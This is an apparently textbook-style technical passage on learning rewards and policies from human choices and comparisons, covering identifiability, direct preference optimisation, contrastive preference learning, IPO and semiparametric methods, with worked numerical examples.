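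The pseudo-reward can also predict what the same person would do with fewer options. If the second restaurant drops two of its dishes, the soft value of sitting down there under the pseudo-reward is log(1/3) = −1.099, so going there is worth −1.104, while going to the first is still worth −0.854. Under the softmax rule, the person will then choose the first restaurant 56% of the time, up from 43%. The true rewards give the same prediction. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that the predictions match for any restriction of the available actions, as long as each action still leads where it did before.

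### Assumptions behind the theorem

One assumption is that people take every action at least occasionally. If they never take some action, its pseudo-reward is minus infinity, and if they never reach some state, there are no choices there to count. Estimates for rare actions are also imprecise. An action with a one-in-a-thousand probability may occur once or three times in a thousand visits, and its estimated pseudo-reward differs by 1.1 between the two cases. Confidence intervals for differences in value have to account for this sampling error.

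The analyst must also know how people discount the future. Suppose the analyst assumes a discount factor of 0.25 for the person choosing between restaurants, when it is really 0.5. The pseudo-reward of −1.099 for ordering one of the three dishes then counts for only −0.275, and the second restaurant seems better by 0.02, although the true rewards favour the first under either discount factor. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find that even a mild error in the assumed discount factor or transition law can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. Van der Laan and colleagues treat the discount factor as known, because estimating it from choices requires further assumptions or other data.

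As with annotators of unknown reliability, choices alone cannot separate the size of the rewards from the amount of noise. Without outside information about the noise, choices determine value differences only up to a common positive factor. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* notes that this factor does not change the ranking of policies.

The most important assumption is that people choose soft-optimally, and the same choices cannot test it. Any policy that gives every action a positive probability is soft-optimal for some reward, namely the policy's own logarithm. Someone who often picks the worse restaurant out of habit would look exactly like someone who prefers it. The theorem therefore guarantees correct differences under the reward that the model attributes to people, which may differ from their actual reward if they make systematic mistakes.

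Determining absolute values requires a further assumption, called a *normalisation*. The analyst picks a reference policy and specifies its average immediate reward in each state. Economists often assume, for example, that doing nothing has zero reward. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that exactly one compatible reward satisfies such a condition. Whether it is the true reward depends on whether the condition is true. In the example with L and R, assuming that R, x and y all have zero reward gives L a value of 1 instead of its true value of 2, but the difference between L and R is still correct.

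### Perfect choices reveal less

People who always choose the best action reveal less about the reward than people who sometimes choose a worse one. If someone always picks L over R, we learn only that L is worth more, and the gap could be 0.01 or 1,000. If they pick L 73.1% of the time, we can infer from the softmax rule that the gap is 1.

Skalse and Abate prove that softmax choices determine the ranking of all policies in the environment where people made them. Perfect choices determine which policies are best, but usually not how the rest compare. If someone always chooses A, their rewards for A, B and C could be 2, 1 and 0, which makes B better than C, or 2, 0 and 1, which makes C better than B. The only setting where perfect choices always determine the full ranking has one state and two actions, since a policy there is better the more often it takes the better action.

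A very large family of rewards shares the same best policies, and Skalse and Abate show how to construct all of them. One first chooses any number ψ(s) as the new value of each state. Every optimal action then gets a reward that, added to the discounted average of ψ in the next state, equals ψ(s), and every other action gets any reward that makes this total smaller. In the example with L and R, suppose the starting state has a value of 10 and x and y have a value of 0. The reward must then be 10 for L and 0 in x and y. Always choosing L stays optimal for any reward for R below 10, whether 9.99 or −1,000.

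Noise helps with comparisons for the same reason. If people never made mistakes, they would choose the better option every time, however small the gap in reward. Skalse and colleagues show that noisy comparisons are more informative than perfect ones, because we can infer the size of the gap from how often people choose the worse option. They warn that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on having unlimited data. A small error in the assumed link function can therefore change the inferred gaps, even if the options are still ranked correctly.

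### Comparing whole histories and fragments

In sequential decisions, what comparisons reveal also depends on what people compare. Comparisons of whole histories reveal the total reward but not when it arrives. Suppose people compare choosing L and then reaching x, which is worth 2 in total, with choosing R and then reaching y, which is worth 1. The Bradley-Terry model implies that they prefer the first history 73.1% of the time. They would prefer it just as often if choosing L gave the full reward of 2 and reaching x gave none.

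Now suppose people compare only the second steps, x and y. Under the true reward, x earns 4 and y earns 0, and people prefer x 98.2% of the time. If the reward for x were instead given in advance, at L, both steps would earn 0 and people would prefer each half of the time. Comparing fragments can therefore distinguish reward functions that comparing whole histories cannot.

Skalse and colleagues work out which changes to the reward different comparisons cannot rule out. Comparisons of whole histories cannot rule out shaping that gives every starting state the same potential, or changes to rewards for steps that can never occur. Comparisons of all possible fragments determine the reward for every step that can occur. This requires unusually flexible questions, including comparisons between a single step and no step at all. If both fragments always have the same length, as with video clips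 of equal duration, the comparisons cannot reveal a constant added to every step's reward.

An analyst who only wants to rank policies in the same environment does not need this extra detail. If there is one starting state, the reward shaping that comparisons of whole histories leave undetermined shifts every policy's value by the same amount. If there are several, the result holds in this form only if people compare histories that begin in different states. Without those comparisons, each starting state may have its own added constant, but these constants cancel when two policies face the same mix of starting states.

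### Which changes each target tolerates

Choosing the best response and computing a penalised policy both use the reward to decide how to respond, but the penalised policy depends on more of it. With a single prompt x, the best penalised policy gives each response y a probability proportional to

π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

Adding a constant to every reward multiplies each response's unnormalised probability by the same factor, so the penalised policy does not change. Doubling the rewards does change it. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, doubling rewards of 2, 1 and 0 raises the probability of A from 0.665 to 0.867, although A is the best response in both cases. An analyst who does not know how reliable the annotators are can therefore still identify the best response, but not the penalised policy for a given β.

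For sequential decisions, Skalse and colleagues prove that shaping the reward does not change the policy that maximises reward plus a bonus for varied actions, but scaling the reward can change it. The same holds for a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, because that penalty is equivalent to adding β log π_ref to the reward and including the bonus.

Ranking all policies requires knowing more about the reward than choosing the best policy does, but it doesn't require knowing the reward exactly. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies the same way exactly when they differ only by shaping and multiplication by a positive number. When rewards may also depend on the next state, one can shift reward between an action's possible outcomes without affecting the ranking, as long as the action's expected reward stays the same.

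The table shows how three kinds of change to the reward affect each target. With a single prompt, shaping means adding a constant for that prompt. The last column covers changes that keep the same actions optimal but are neither shaping nor scaling.

| Target | Shaping | Multiplying all rewards by a positive number | Other changes that keep the best actions best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to each prompt | No effect | No effect | No effect |
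| Penalised policy, with β fixed | No effect | Usually changes | Changes |
| Ranking of all policies | No effect | No effect | Changes |
| Difference in value between two policies | No effect | Multiplied by the same number | Can change |
| Absolute value of a policy | Shifts by the average of c over starting states | Multiplied by the same number | Can change |
| Value in a changed environment | Can change, as can differences in value | Multiplied by the same number | Can change |

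## Fitting a policy directly to comparisons

Bradley-Terry comparisons determine the rewards for a prompt up to an added constant, which does not affect the best penalised policy. The comparisons therefore determine the policy that developers use the two-stage method to find. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* how to find this policy in one stage, without a reward model. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), writes the reward in terms of the policy.

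### Deriving the loss

DPO starts from the same objective as the last step of the two-stage method. For a prompt x, the best policy maximises

Σ π(y|x) r(x, y) − β Σ π(y|x) log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)).

The solution has the form given earlier, with Z(x) making the probabilities sum to 1:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

To check this, solve the formula for r(x, y) and put the result into the objective, which becomes

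β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*),

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Only the second term depends on π, and the divergence is smallest when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

Z(x) has a term for every response the model could give, which makes it very expensive to compute for text. Rafailov and colleagues found a way not to compute it. Solved for the reward, the formula is

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

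For the responses A, B and C, with a uniform reference policy and β = 1, Z is (e² + e + 1)/3 = 3.70 and its logarithm is 1.31.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Reference probability | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Best penalised policy | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Log-ratio of the two probabilities | 0.69 | −0.31 | −1.31 |
| Log-ratio plus log Z | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The log-ratios of A and B differ by 1, exactly as their rewards do. Because log Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one reward from the other:

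P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(β log(π*(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π*(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x))),

where σ is the logistic curve. The formula no longer contains a reward or Z(x). One can now replace π* with the policy in training, π_θ, and choose it so that the recorded comparisons are as probable as possible. If a person preferred y_w to y_l, the loss for that comparison is

−log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x))).

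DPO uses the standard loss for a classifier that predicts which response a person preferred. Reinforcement learning requires the model to keep generating new responses during training, whereas DPO needs only the probabilities that the policy being trained and the reference policy give to responses already in the dataset.

At the start of training the two policies are identical, so every log-ratio is 0 and the predicted probability for every pair is one half. Each update makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the update is larger when the current prediction is more wrong. A pair has a weight of 0.05 if the preferred response is ahead by 3, and 0.95 if it is behind by 3. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without these weights could cause the language model to degenerate.

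### The reward inside the policy

DPO does not use a separate reward model, but anyone who has the fitted policy and the reference policy can still compute a reward for any response. The policy's *implicit reward* is β log(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). In the example, it is 0.69 for A, −0.31 for B and −1.31 for C, and the differences between these values are correct.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that the implicit reward can represent any reward function, up to a constant for each prompt. Among the compatible rewards, DPO uses the one for which Z(x) equals 1. This normalisation makes implicit rewards for different prompts impossible to compare, so they cannot show whether the best answer to one question is worth more than the best answer to another. A separate reward model has the same limitation if it is trained only on comparisons between answers to the same prompt.

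The implicit reward is closely related to the pseudo-reward for observed choices. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, the implicit reward is the logarithm of the policy plus log 3. But with observed choices, an analyst estimates the policy by counting what people did, whereas DPO constructs a policy that nobody has followed before.

A developer has to set β before fitting. With β = 0.5, the same comparisons produce a policy with probabilities 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, although the implicit rewards of A and B still differ by 1. With a separate reward model, the developer could change β and repeat only the reinforcement learning.

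### What the derivation assumes

The derivation needs all of the following:

- People's comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model, with a known amount of noise.
- The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, because the formula for π* is specific to it.
- The reference policy gives every response a positive probability.
- The model in training can represent the best penalised policy. When it can't, DPO and the two-stage method may produce different policies.
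- The comparisons cover all the relevant responses, there are enough of them, and training finds the minimum of the loss.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, prove that DPO and the two-stage method have the same solution even when the first assumption fails and people do not follow the Bradley-Terry model, as long as some finite rewards fit the comparisons best. Both methods then lead to the best policy for those rewards, but that policy may be wrong because the rewards may not describe what people want.

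Coverage is easier to overlook. If people compare only A and B, the loss depends only on the ratio of their probabilities. A policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 therefore has the same loss as one that gives them 0.007, 0.003 and 0.990, which nearly always produces C. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes the general point that DPO keeps the ratio of the two compared probabilities near the reference ratio, but not the probabilities themselves. In the two-stage method, the model generates responses during training and the penalty applies to all of them, so a drift towards C would be penalized even though the reward model's score for C would be a guess.

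### First results with language models

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in the two-stage method. In one experiment, models had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier produced the preferences, so the true reward was known. DPO earned a higher reward than PPO at every distance from the reference policy, even when PPO could use the true reward instead of a fitted one. This suggests that PPO optimised the objective less well, since errors in a reward model cannot explain the gap when PPO uses the true reward.

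In another experiment, models trained with DPO and PPO summarised forum posts, with GPT-4 as the judge. DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's about 57%. In a direct comparison, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time, although two people judging the same pair agreed only 65% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had been trained on, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones 36% of the time and PPO's 26%. The dialogue experiment is weaker evidence, because the PPO model came from another source and did no better than the base model.

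The largest models had 6 billion parameters. These experiments showed that a much simpler method could compete with PPO as people then used it, but they could not rule out that fitting a reward is sometimes worthwhile.

### What people compare in a sequence

With robots, people often compare short fragments of behaviour that begin in different states. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people add up the rewards in each fragment and tend to prefer the larger total. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call this total the *partial return* and argue that people judge something else, the *regret*. This measures how far the actions in a fragment fall short of the best available ones:

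regret = Σ (V*(s) − Q*(s, a)), summed over the steps of the fragment.

V*(s) is the value of acting optimally from state s, and Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The difference Q*(s, a) − V*(s) is the *advantage* of the action, so regret is minus the sum of the advantages.

Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a door five steps away, without discounting. In one fragment it takes two steps towards the door, and in another, two steps away. Both have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts that people will choose each fragment half the time. The fragment that approaches the door has zero regret, because every step was optimal. The other leaves the robot seven steps from the door after two wasted steps, so its regret is 4. With a logistic link function, the regret model predicts that people will prefer the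 approach 98.2% of the time.

The two accounts also differ in what can be learned from comparisons. If declining brings 0, a bet that wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability is worth taking, but it would not be if the prize were 9. In both cases, people who compare outcomes by partial return without error prefer winning to declining and declining to losing, so their answers do not show whether to bet. People who compare by regret judge the decision rather than its outcome, so they prefer betting when the prize is 11, even if the bet loses, and declining when it is 9. Knox and colleagues prove that error-free comparisons by regret always determine the optimal policies if they cover every pair of fragments of a given length. These comparisons are informative partly because of a demanding assumption, that people can already recognise good decisions.

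Knox and colleagues tested the two accounts on participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, showing them a delivery vehicle on a grid. The vehicle gained 50 points for reaching its destination, lost 50 for running into a sheep, and lost a point or two on most moves. The regret model predicted people's preferences better than the partial return model did. Rewards fitted with the regret model also led to policies that better matched people's interests.

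This evidence for regret comes from a simple, predictable environment where participants had training and could often see the best route, so it may not carry over to tasks that judges understand poorly. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training and the wording of the question can influence which they judge.

The dispute matters less for single answers from a language model. When two fragments start in the same state, run to the end and involve no chance, the values of the intermediate states cancel and both accounts predict the same preferences. *SparsePO* (2024) uses this equivalence to write the preference between two texts as a difference in advantages summed over their tokens (the words or word pieces a model produces one at a time).

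### Contrastive preference learning

If people compare fragments by regret, a policy can be fitted to their comparisons in much the same way as in DPO. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, start from a person whose optimal behaviour is soft-optimal. The logarithm of such a policy is Q(s, a) − W(s), the action value minus the soft value of the state, which is the advantage of the action here. If α sets the amount of randomness in the policy,

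A*(s, a) = α log π*(a|s).

Contrastive preference learning (CPL) scores each fragment by the discounted sum of α log π_θ(a|s) over its steps, then applies the logistic function to the difference between two scores to get the probability that one fragment is preferred. As in DPO, training maximizes the likelihood of the recorded preferences. The scores contain no unknown constant that has to cancel, so the fragments can start in different states. Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is a special case of CPL in which the fragments have a single step and start in the same state.

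In the earlier example with L and R, the advantages equal the pseudo-rewards, so people who compare by regret will prefer L to R as often as they would choose it. If they compare only the second steps, x and y, they will have no preference, because there is nothing to decide in either state. People who compare by reward would nearly always prefer x. Like observed choices, comparisons by regret therefore can't distinguish between reward functions that differ only by shaping.

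Hejna and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons, CPL recovers the soft-optimal policy π*. Always taking the most probable action under π* can therefore be a mistake. In the example with two restaurants, the person goes more often to the one with three dishes, although someone following a fixed rule would get more reward at the other. A smaller α reduces this effect.

With limited data, many policies can fit the comparisons equally well, and some favour actions that do not appear in the data. Hejna and colleagues therefore give less weight to the score of the rejected fragment. As a result, raising both scores by the same amount lowers the loss instead of leaving it unchanged, which draws the policy towards actions in the data.

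Two later methods change the derivation. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) adds a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, so the advantage becomes α log(π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)). Setting the policy equal to the reference then implies that people have no preference between any two fragments. *Preference Goal Tuning* (2024) applies a loss like DPO's to whole trajectories, but freezes the policy's parameters and adjusts only a goal signal that steers it. The derivation is then exact only if some setting of the signal produces the behaviour that is best under the penalised objective.

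Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six simulated robot tasks. With one comparison per fragment and direct access to the robot's state, it beat a two-stage method on five of them. When the robot worked from images, the two methods performed about equally well on most tasks, but CPL trained in 10.2 hours instead of 16.5 and used 2.1 million parameters instead of 9.6 million. A program generated the comparisons according to regret, as CPL assumes people do, so the experiment did not test whether people actually compare this way.

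### Rewarding closeness to preferred behaviour

An, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, do not derive their method from a hidden reward at all. They assume that a good policy acts more like the fragment people preferred than like the one they rejected. For each fragment, they measure the average distance d between the actions in it and the actions the policy would take in the same states. The score for a comparison is

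log [exp(−d_w) / (exp(−d_w) + exp(−λ d_l))],

where d_w is the distance to the preferred fragment, d_l is the distance to the rejected one, and λ is between 0 and 1.

If λ were 1, a policy with distances of 0.2 and 0.8 would score the same as one with distances of 1.2 and 1.8, because only the difference would count. With λ = 0.5, the scores are −0.60 and −0.85, so the policy that stays closer to the preferred fragment scores higher. This policy has no implicit reward that a formula like DPO's could recover. The score's assumption is also a weakness when both fragments are poor, because the score still draws the policy towards the less poor one.

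The method, which An and colleagues call DPPO, still has two stages. People label between 100 and 500 pairs of fragments, depending on the task. A classifier learns to predict their preferences and then labels pairs from a much larger collection. The policy trains on those labels. Unlike a reward model, the classifier judges whole fragments and does not have to score each step. An and colleagues keep only its prediction of which fragment is better and discard its confidence.

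DPPO did best on a simulated robotic hand that had to manipulate a pen. It scored 75.7 on average, compared with 48.0 for the better of two methods that fitted a reward model. Two reinforcement learning methods that were given the true reward scored 43.3 and 52.6, so DPPO's advantage cannot come only from avoiding errors in the reward. An and colleagues suspect that methods that learn values perform poorly with the hand's 24 dimensions of movement.

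CPL and DPPO have both been tested on human comparisons of two simulated walking robots, Hopper and Walker. Both sets of experiments also included Preference Transformer, a two-stage method. The table gives normalised scores, where higher is better.

| Task and data | DPPO | Two-stage, DPPO experiments | CPL | Two-stage, CPL experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 73.2 | 59.7 | 72.4 | 78.9 |
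| Hopper, medium-expert | 107.2 | 67.8 | 109.1 | 86.7 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 50.9 | 43.3 | 48.3 | 76.6 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 108.6 | 109.8 | 109.2 | 110.2 |

The two direct methods score about the same, but the reported scores for the two-stage method differ by as much as 33 points, so whether direct methods look better depends largely on which of those scores one uses. Hopper with medium-expert data is the only case where direct methods are clearly better either way. Hejna and colleagues suggest that CPL did badly on Walker with medium-replay data because the only labeller followed preset rules, which may not match regret. Because they had so few human labels, they trained a preference classifier first, as An and colleagues did.

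### Maximising the chance of being preferred

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues drop the Bradley-Terry step in identity preference optimisation (IPO). They start with a general objective that applies an increasing function to the probability that people prefer one response to another, then subtracts the usual penalty. If the function is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and people follow the Bradley-Terry model, the objective leads to the same policy as DPO. Log-odds grow without limit as preferences approach certainty, so raising a preference from 99% to 99.9% counts more than five times as much as raising one from 50% to 60%.

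This can make DPO overfit. Suppose A and B are the only two responses, and people prefer A 80% of the time. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, DPO should give A 80% of the time. If only three people compare the responses, there is a 51% chance that they all pick A. If they all do, the reward gap that best fits their answers is infinite, so DPO pushes the probability of B towards zero however strong the penalty is. The two-stage method has the same problem in theory, but developers usually keep reward models from fitting the data so closely. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this underfitting makes the two-stage method more robust in practice.

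IPO uses the probability itself instead of its log-odds. It maximises

Σ π(y) p(y ≻ μ) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where p(y ≻ μ) is the probability that people prefer y to a response drawn from μ, the policy that supplied the responses for comparison. The resulting loss for a single comparison is

(log(π_θ(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)) − log(π_θ(y_l) / π_ref(y_l)) − 1/(2β))².

IPO's squared error gives each comparison a finite target. With the same two responses, IPO produces A 57% of the time if the true preference for A is 80%, and 62% of the time if all three people pick A. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) attributes the difference between DPO and IPO to DPO's implicit reward, which can grow until it outweighs the penalty, whereas a probability cannot exceed 1.

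IPO also relies on a reward. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as the two-stage objective with a different reward, the probability of beating a response from the reference policy. For A, B and C, with a uniform reference policy and a tie counted as half a win, these rewards are 0.70, 0.50 and 0.30. With β = 1, the best policy gives the three responses probabilities of 0.403, 0.329 and 0.268, much closer to uniform than DPO's. With β = 0.2, the probabilities are 0.671, 0.242 and 0.087, almost the same as DPO's with β = 1, so the same β has different effects in the two methods.

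The penalty can also leave a rejected response more likely than the preferred one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves this can happen even when the IPO loss is zero. If the reference policy makes the rejected response 20 times as likely as the preferred one and β is 0.2, a policy with zero loss still makes it about 1.6 times as likely. The objective rewards staying near the reference policy as well as following people's preferences, so this can happen even when optimisation succeeds.

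Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on problems with three or four responses. In one, people's preferences among three of the responses formed a cycle. DPO chose a response that beat one other response 99% of the time but lost to the rest 75% of the time. IPO chose one that beat every other response 75% of the time. The cycle alone can't explain this difference, because when people compare every pair equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their share of wins and would also put IPO's choice first. The result must depend on how the experimenters sampled the comparisons or trained the policies.

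Sampling matters for IPO too, because p(y ≻ μ) depends on which responses μ supplies. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) writes IPO's best policy as an explicit function of people's preferences, the reference policy and μ, so the effect of each can be studied separately. In the earlier cycle, people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 60% of the time. If μ supplies each response equally often, all three win half of their comparisons, and IPO favours none of them. If 60% of the responses are B and the rest are split evenly between A and C, A wins 54% of the time, B 50% and C 46%, so IPO favours A. If the trained policy then supplies the responses for the next round and 60% of them are A, IPO favours C.

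## Learning without a known choice model or a closed formula

DPO relies on a known link between differences in reward and people's preferences, and on a formula that connects the best policy to the reward. The link may be unknown, since people may respond to differences in reward more or less sharply than the logistic curve DPO assumes. The formula fails when chance affects what follows an action. Newer methods drop the known link, the formula or both, but each makes another assumption instead.

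### What a wrong link does

Suppose A, B and C have rewards 2, 1 and 0, but the true link is twice as steep as the logistic curve. A then beats B with probability 0.881 instead of 0.731. A method that assumes the Bradley-Terry model fits this with a reward gap of 2, which gives rewards of 4, 2 and 0. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, the three responses get probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016 instead of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The order is right, but the divergence from the reference policy is 0.66 instead of 0.27. The two-stage method has the same error if it fits its rewards with the logistic link, and collecting more comparisons does not correct it.

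A developer can undo this error by limiting the divergence instead of setting β. Doubling β restores the correct probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so a developer who limited the divergence to 0.27 would reach the right policy under either link.

Assuming a link with the wrong shape causes more lasting errors. Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards of 3, 2 and 0. Half the judges add 1.5 to the reward of whichever response they see first, the other half add 1.5 to the second, and all of them are otherwise four times as reliable as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. A beats B only 56% of the time, but B beats C 94% of the time and A beats C 99.9% of the time. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair gives a reward gap of 0.34 between A and B and 3.31 between B and C. The second gap is estimated to be about ten times as large as the first, although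 it is actually twice as large.

At a divergence of 0.385, the best policy gives the three responses probabilities of 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035, while the policy based on the fitted rewards gives them 0.595, 0.397 and 0.008. The average reward falls from 2.64 to 2.58, a small loss that no choice of β can remove.

### One index and an unknown curve

*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) shows how to learn a policy without specifying the link. The target is the policy π* with the highest average reward among those whose average divergence from the reference policy is at most κ. If always giving the highest-reward response would exceed this limit, the average divergence of π* is exactly κ. With the Kullback-Leibler divergence, π* is then the best penalised policy described earlier, with β set to the value β* that makes the divergence equal to κ.

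Now let h(x, y) = log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). As in DPO, the reward is β* h(x, y) plus a constant for each prompt, which cancels in comparisons. If Φ is the true link, then

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = Φ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) = Φ(β* t) = Ψ(t), with t = h(x, y₁) − h(x, y₂).

Since Φ is unknown, we can absorb β* into the unknown curve Ψ. People's preferences then depend on the prompt and the two responses only through a single number t, the *index*, which we can compute from any candidate policy. Economists call this a *single-index model*. DPO uses the same index but fixes the curve in advance.

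In the example with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and β* = 1, the index is 1 for A against B and 2 for A against C. A policy with indices of 2 and 4 would fit the comparisons equally well with a curve half as steep. This ambiguity is harmless because the two policies become identical once the developer rescales them to the same divergence. The learner therefore needs to find the log-ratios h only up to a positive factor and a constant for each prompt. Kallus proves that the error in the rescaled policy is at most a constant times the remaining error in h.

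Economists have studied such models since the 1970s and 1980s, mostly to estimate the parameters of people's preferences, which requires strict conditions. Kallus needs to learn only the policy, so the index can come from something as flexible as a language model.

Two assumptions replace the known link. The policy class must contain the best policy, and the same unknown link must apply to every comparison. Some judges can be careful and others careless, as long as the chance of getting a careful one is the same for every comparison. But if judges are noisier about mathematics than about jokes, the index alone no longer determines the preference rates.

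### Why a third response helps

When the curve relating reward gaps to choice probabilities is unknown, comparisons still show which gaps are larger, because people agree more about larger gaps. Learning a policy also requires knowing how much larger they are. Kallus gives a condition under which any policy that fits the preferences perfectly is the right one after rescaling. The condition is that if the true index t* is a non-decreasing function m of a candidate's index t, then the true log-ratios must equal the candidate's multiplied by some number a ≥ 0, plus a constant for each prompt.

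The condition can fail when each prompt has only two possible responses. Suppose the reward gap is 1 for one prompt and 2 for another. People agree more about the second prompt, but this is equally consistent with gaps of 1 and 10. The difference matters because the limit applies to the average divergence over both prompts, so the learner has to decide how much divergence to allow on each.

A third response helps because A's lead over C must equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. In the example with the steep link, A beats B 88.1% of the time, and B beats C equally often. If the link is strictly increasing, equal rates imply equal leads, so A's lead over C is twice its lead over B. A divergence limit of 0.27 then gives the correct policy of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 for A, B and C, even though the link is unknown.

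When the rewards are 3, 2 and 0, all three rates differ, so this argument does not work. But suppose a fourth response has a reward of 1. B beats it 56% of the time, and it beats C at the same rate. B therefore leads C by two steps, each as large as A's lead over B.

The general proof uses the same idea. Because gaps add up, the function m must satisfy

m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v),

which mathematicians call Cauchy's functional equation. Its only non-decreasing solutions are straight lines through zero, provided that the gaps fill a whole interval. A few isolated gaps are not enough, so the data need many different prompts and responses.

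The comparisons must also cover the responses that the new policy might give. Drawing both responses in every pair from the reference policy is an easy way to do this, because the divergence limit keeps the new policy among responses that the reference policy can produce.

### Three ways to fit the policy

Kallus proposes three learners, which treat the unknown curve differently.

For each candidate policy, the *profiled* learner sorts the comparisons by the policy's index and fits the non-decreasing curve that makes the recorded choices most probable. This curve is easy to compute. If the sorted outcomes are 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, where 1 means that the second response won, the algorithm averages the two that are out of order and returns 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. The learner then picks the policy whose curve fits best. Kallus proves that it finds the right policy with enough data, but not how quickly it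 does so as the data grows. The fitted curve is a step function, which makes the loss rough and hard to optimise.

The *orthogonalised* learner replaces the staircase with a smooth curve. Its estimate at each index value is the share of comparisons with a similar index that the second response won. The loss is orthogonal, meaning that errors in this curve affect the policy only to second order, so halving the error in the curve cuts its effect on the policy to roughly a quarter. If the curve is smooth enough, not knowing the link therefore does not slow the rate at which the policy error shrinks. Because the estimated curve may slope downwards, a policy that prefers the worst responses can fit as well as one that prefers the best. The learner has to check afterwards that the second response wins more often at higher index values, and reverse the index if it does not.

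The *ranking* learner never estimates the curve. It takes one comparison that the second response won and another that the second response lost, and it looks for a policy whose index is higher in the first case. If the curve is increasing, the true index orders such cases correctly more often than any other. This ordering is a step function of the policy, so in practice Kallus replaces it with a smooth loss. If sᵢ is the amount by which the index favours the winner of comparison i, the loss for comparisons i and j is

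log(1 + exp(−sᵢ − sⱼ)).

DPO's loss has the same form but uses one comparison at a time. The smooth version reintroduces the logistic curve, and the theorem for the ranking learner doesn't apply directly to this version.

For simple classes of policies, the errors of the orthogonalised and ranking learners both shrink at about 1/√n with n comparisons. For richer classes, the ranking learner's error can shrink much more slowly. In one case that Kallus works out, the orthogonalised learner's error shrinks at about n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much data, while the ranking learner's error shrinks at about n^(−1/12), so halving it takes 4,096 times as much. These rates are upper bounds on the errors, and the actual difference may be smaller.

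An even weaker assumption is that people choose the better response more than half the time, with noise that may vary between comparisons. Economists' methods for this case use only which response is better, not the relative sizes of the gaps between responses. That information usually isn't enough to determine the policy under a divergence limit, except for very simple indices.

### Tests with simulated judges

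Kallus first tested the learners on simulated choices among ten actions. Each situation consisted of 20 random numbers, a randomly chosen neural network determined the rewards, and each learner saw 1,000 comparisons. The judges favoured one position or the other by s, as in the earlier example, with s between 0 and 1.5. At s = 0, the link is logistic. Kallus rescaled every policy, including DPO's, to a divergence of 0.2. This removed any error in the link's steepness, so the experiment tested its shape.

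Across 1,000 repetitions, all the methods did well when the link was logistic. DPO's average reward fell as s grew. The ranking learner's reward held up under small departures from the logistic curve but fell under larger ones, which is consistent with its use of a logistic loss. The orthogonalised learner did best at every value of s. The profiled learner's reward was lower but stayed roughly flat. The learners used the same type of network that generated the rewards, so the policy class contained the best policy by design.

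The other experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, and 5,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. The model wrote two responses of up to 128 tokens to each prompt. A separate reward model scored the responses, and Kallus treated these scores as the true rewards and used them to simulate the judges' choices. He then used each method to train the language model for 25 updates of 16 comparisons each, and compared the results at a divergence of 0.5.

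The methods gave similar results when the link was logistic. As the link moved further from logistic, DPO's reward fell more than that of the other methods. The orthogonalised learner, which did best in the first experiment, was noisy in this one, as was the profiled learner. The ranking learner was the most stable. Kallus ran the experiment only four times, tested each policy on 64 prompts, and advises reading the results qualitatively. Both experiments used simulated judges, so they do not show how far real people depart from the logistic curve or how much DPO loses in practice.

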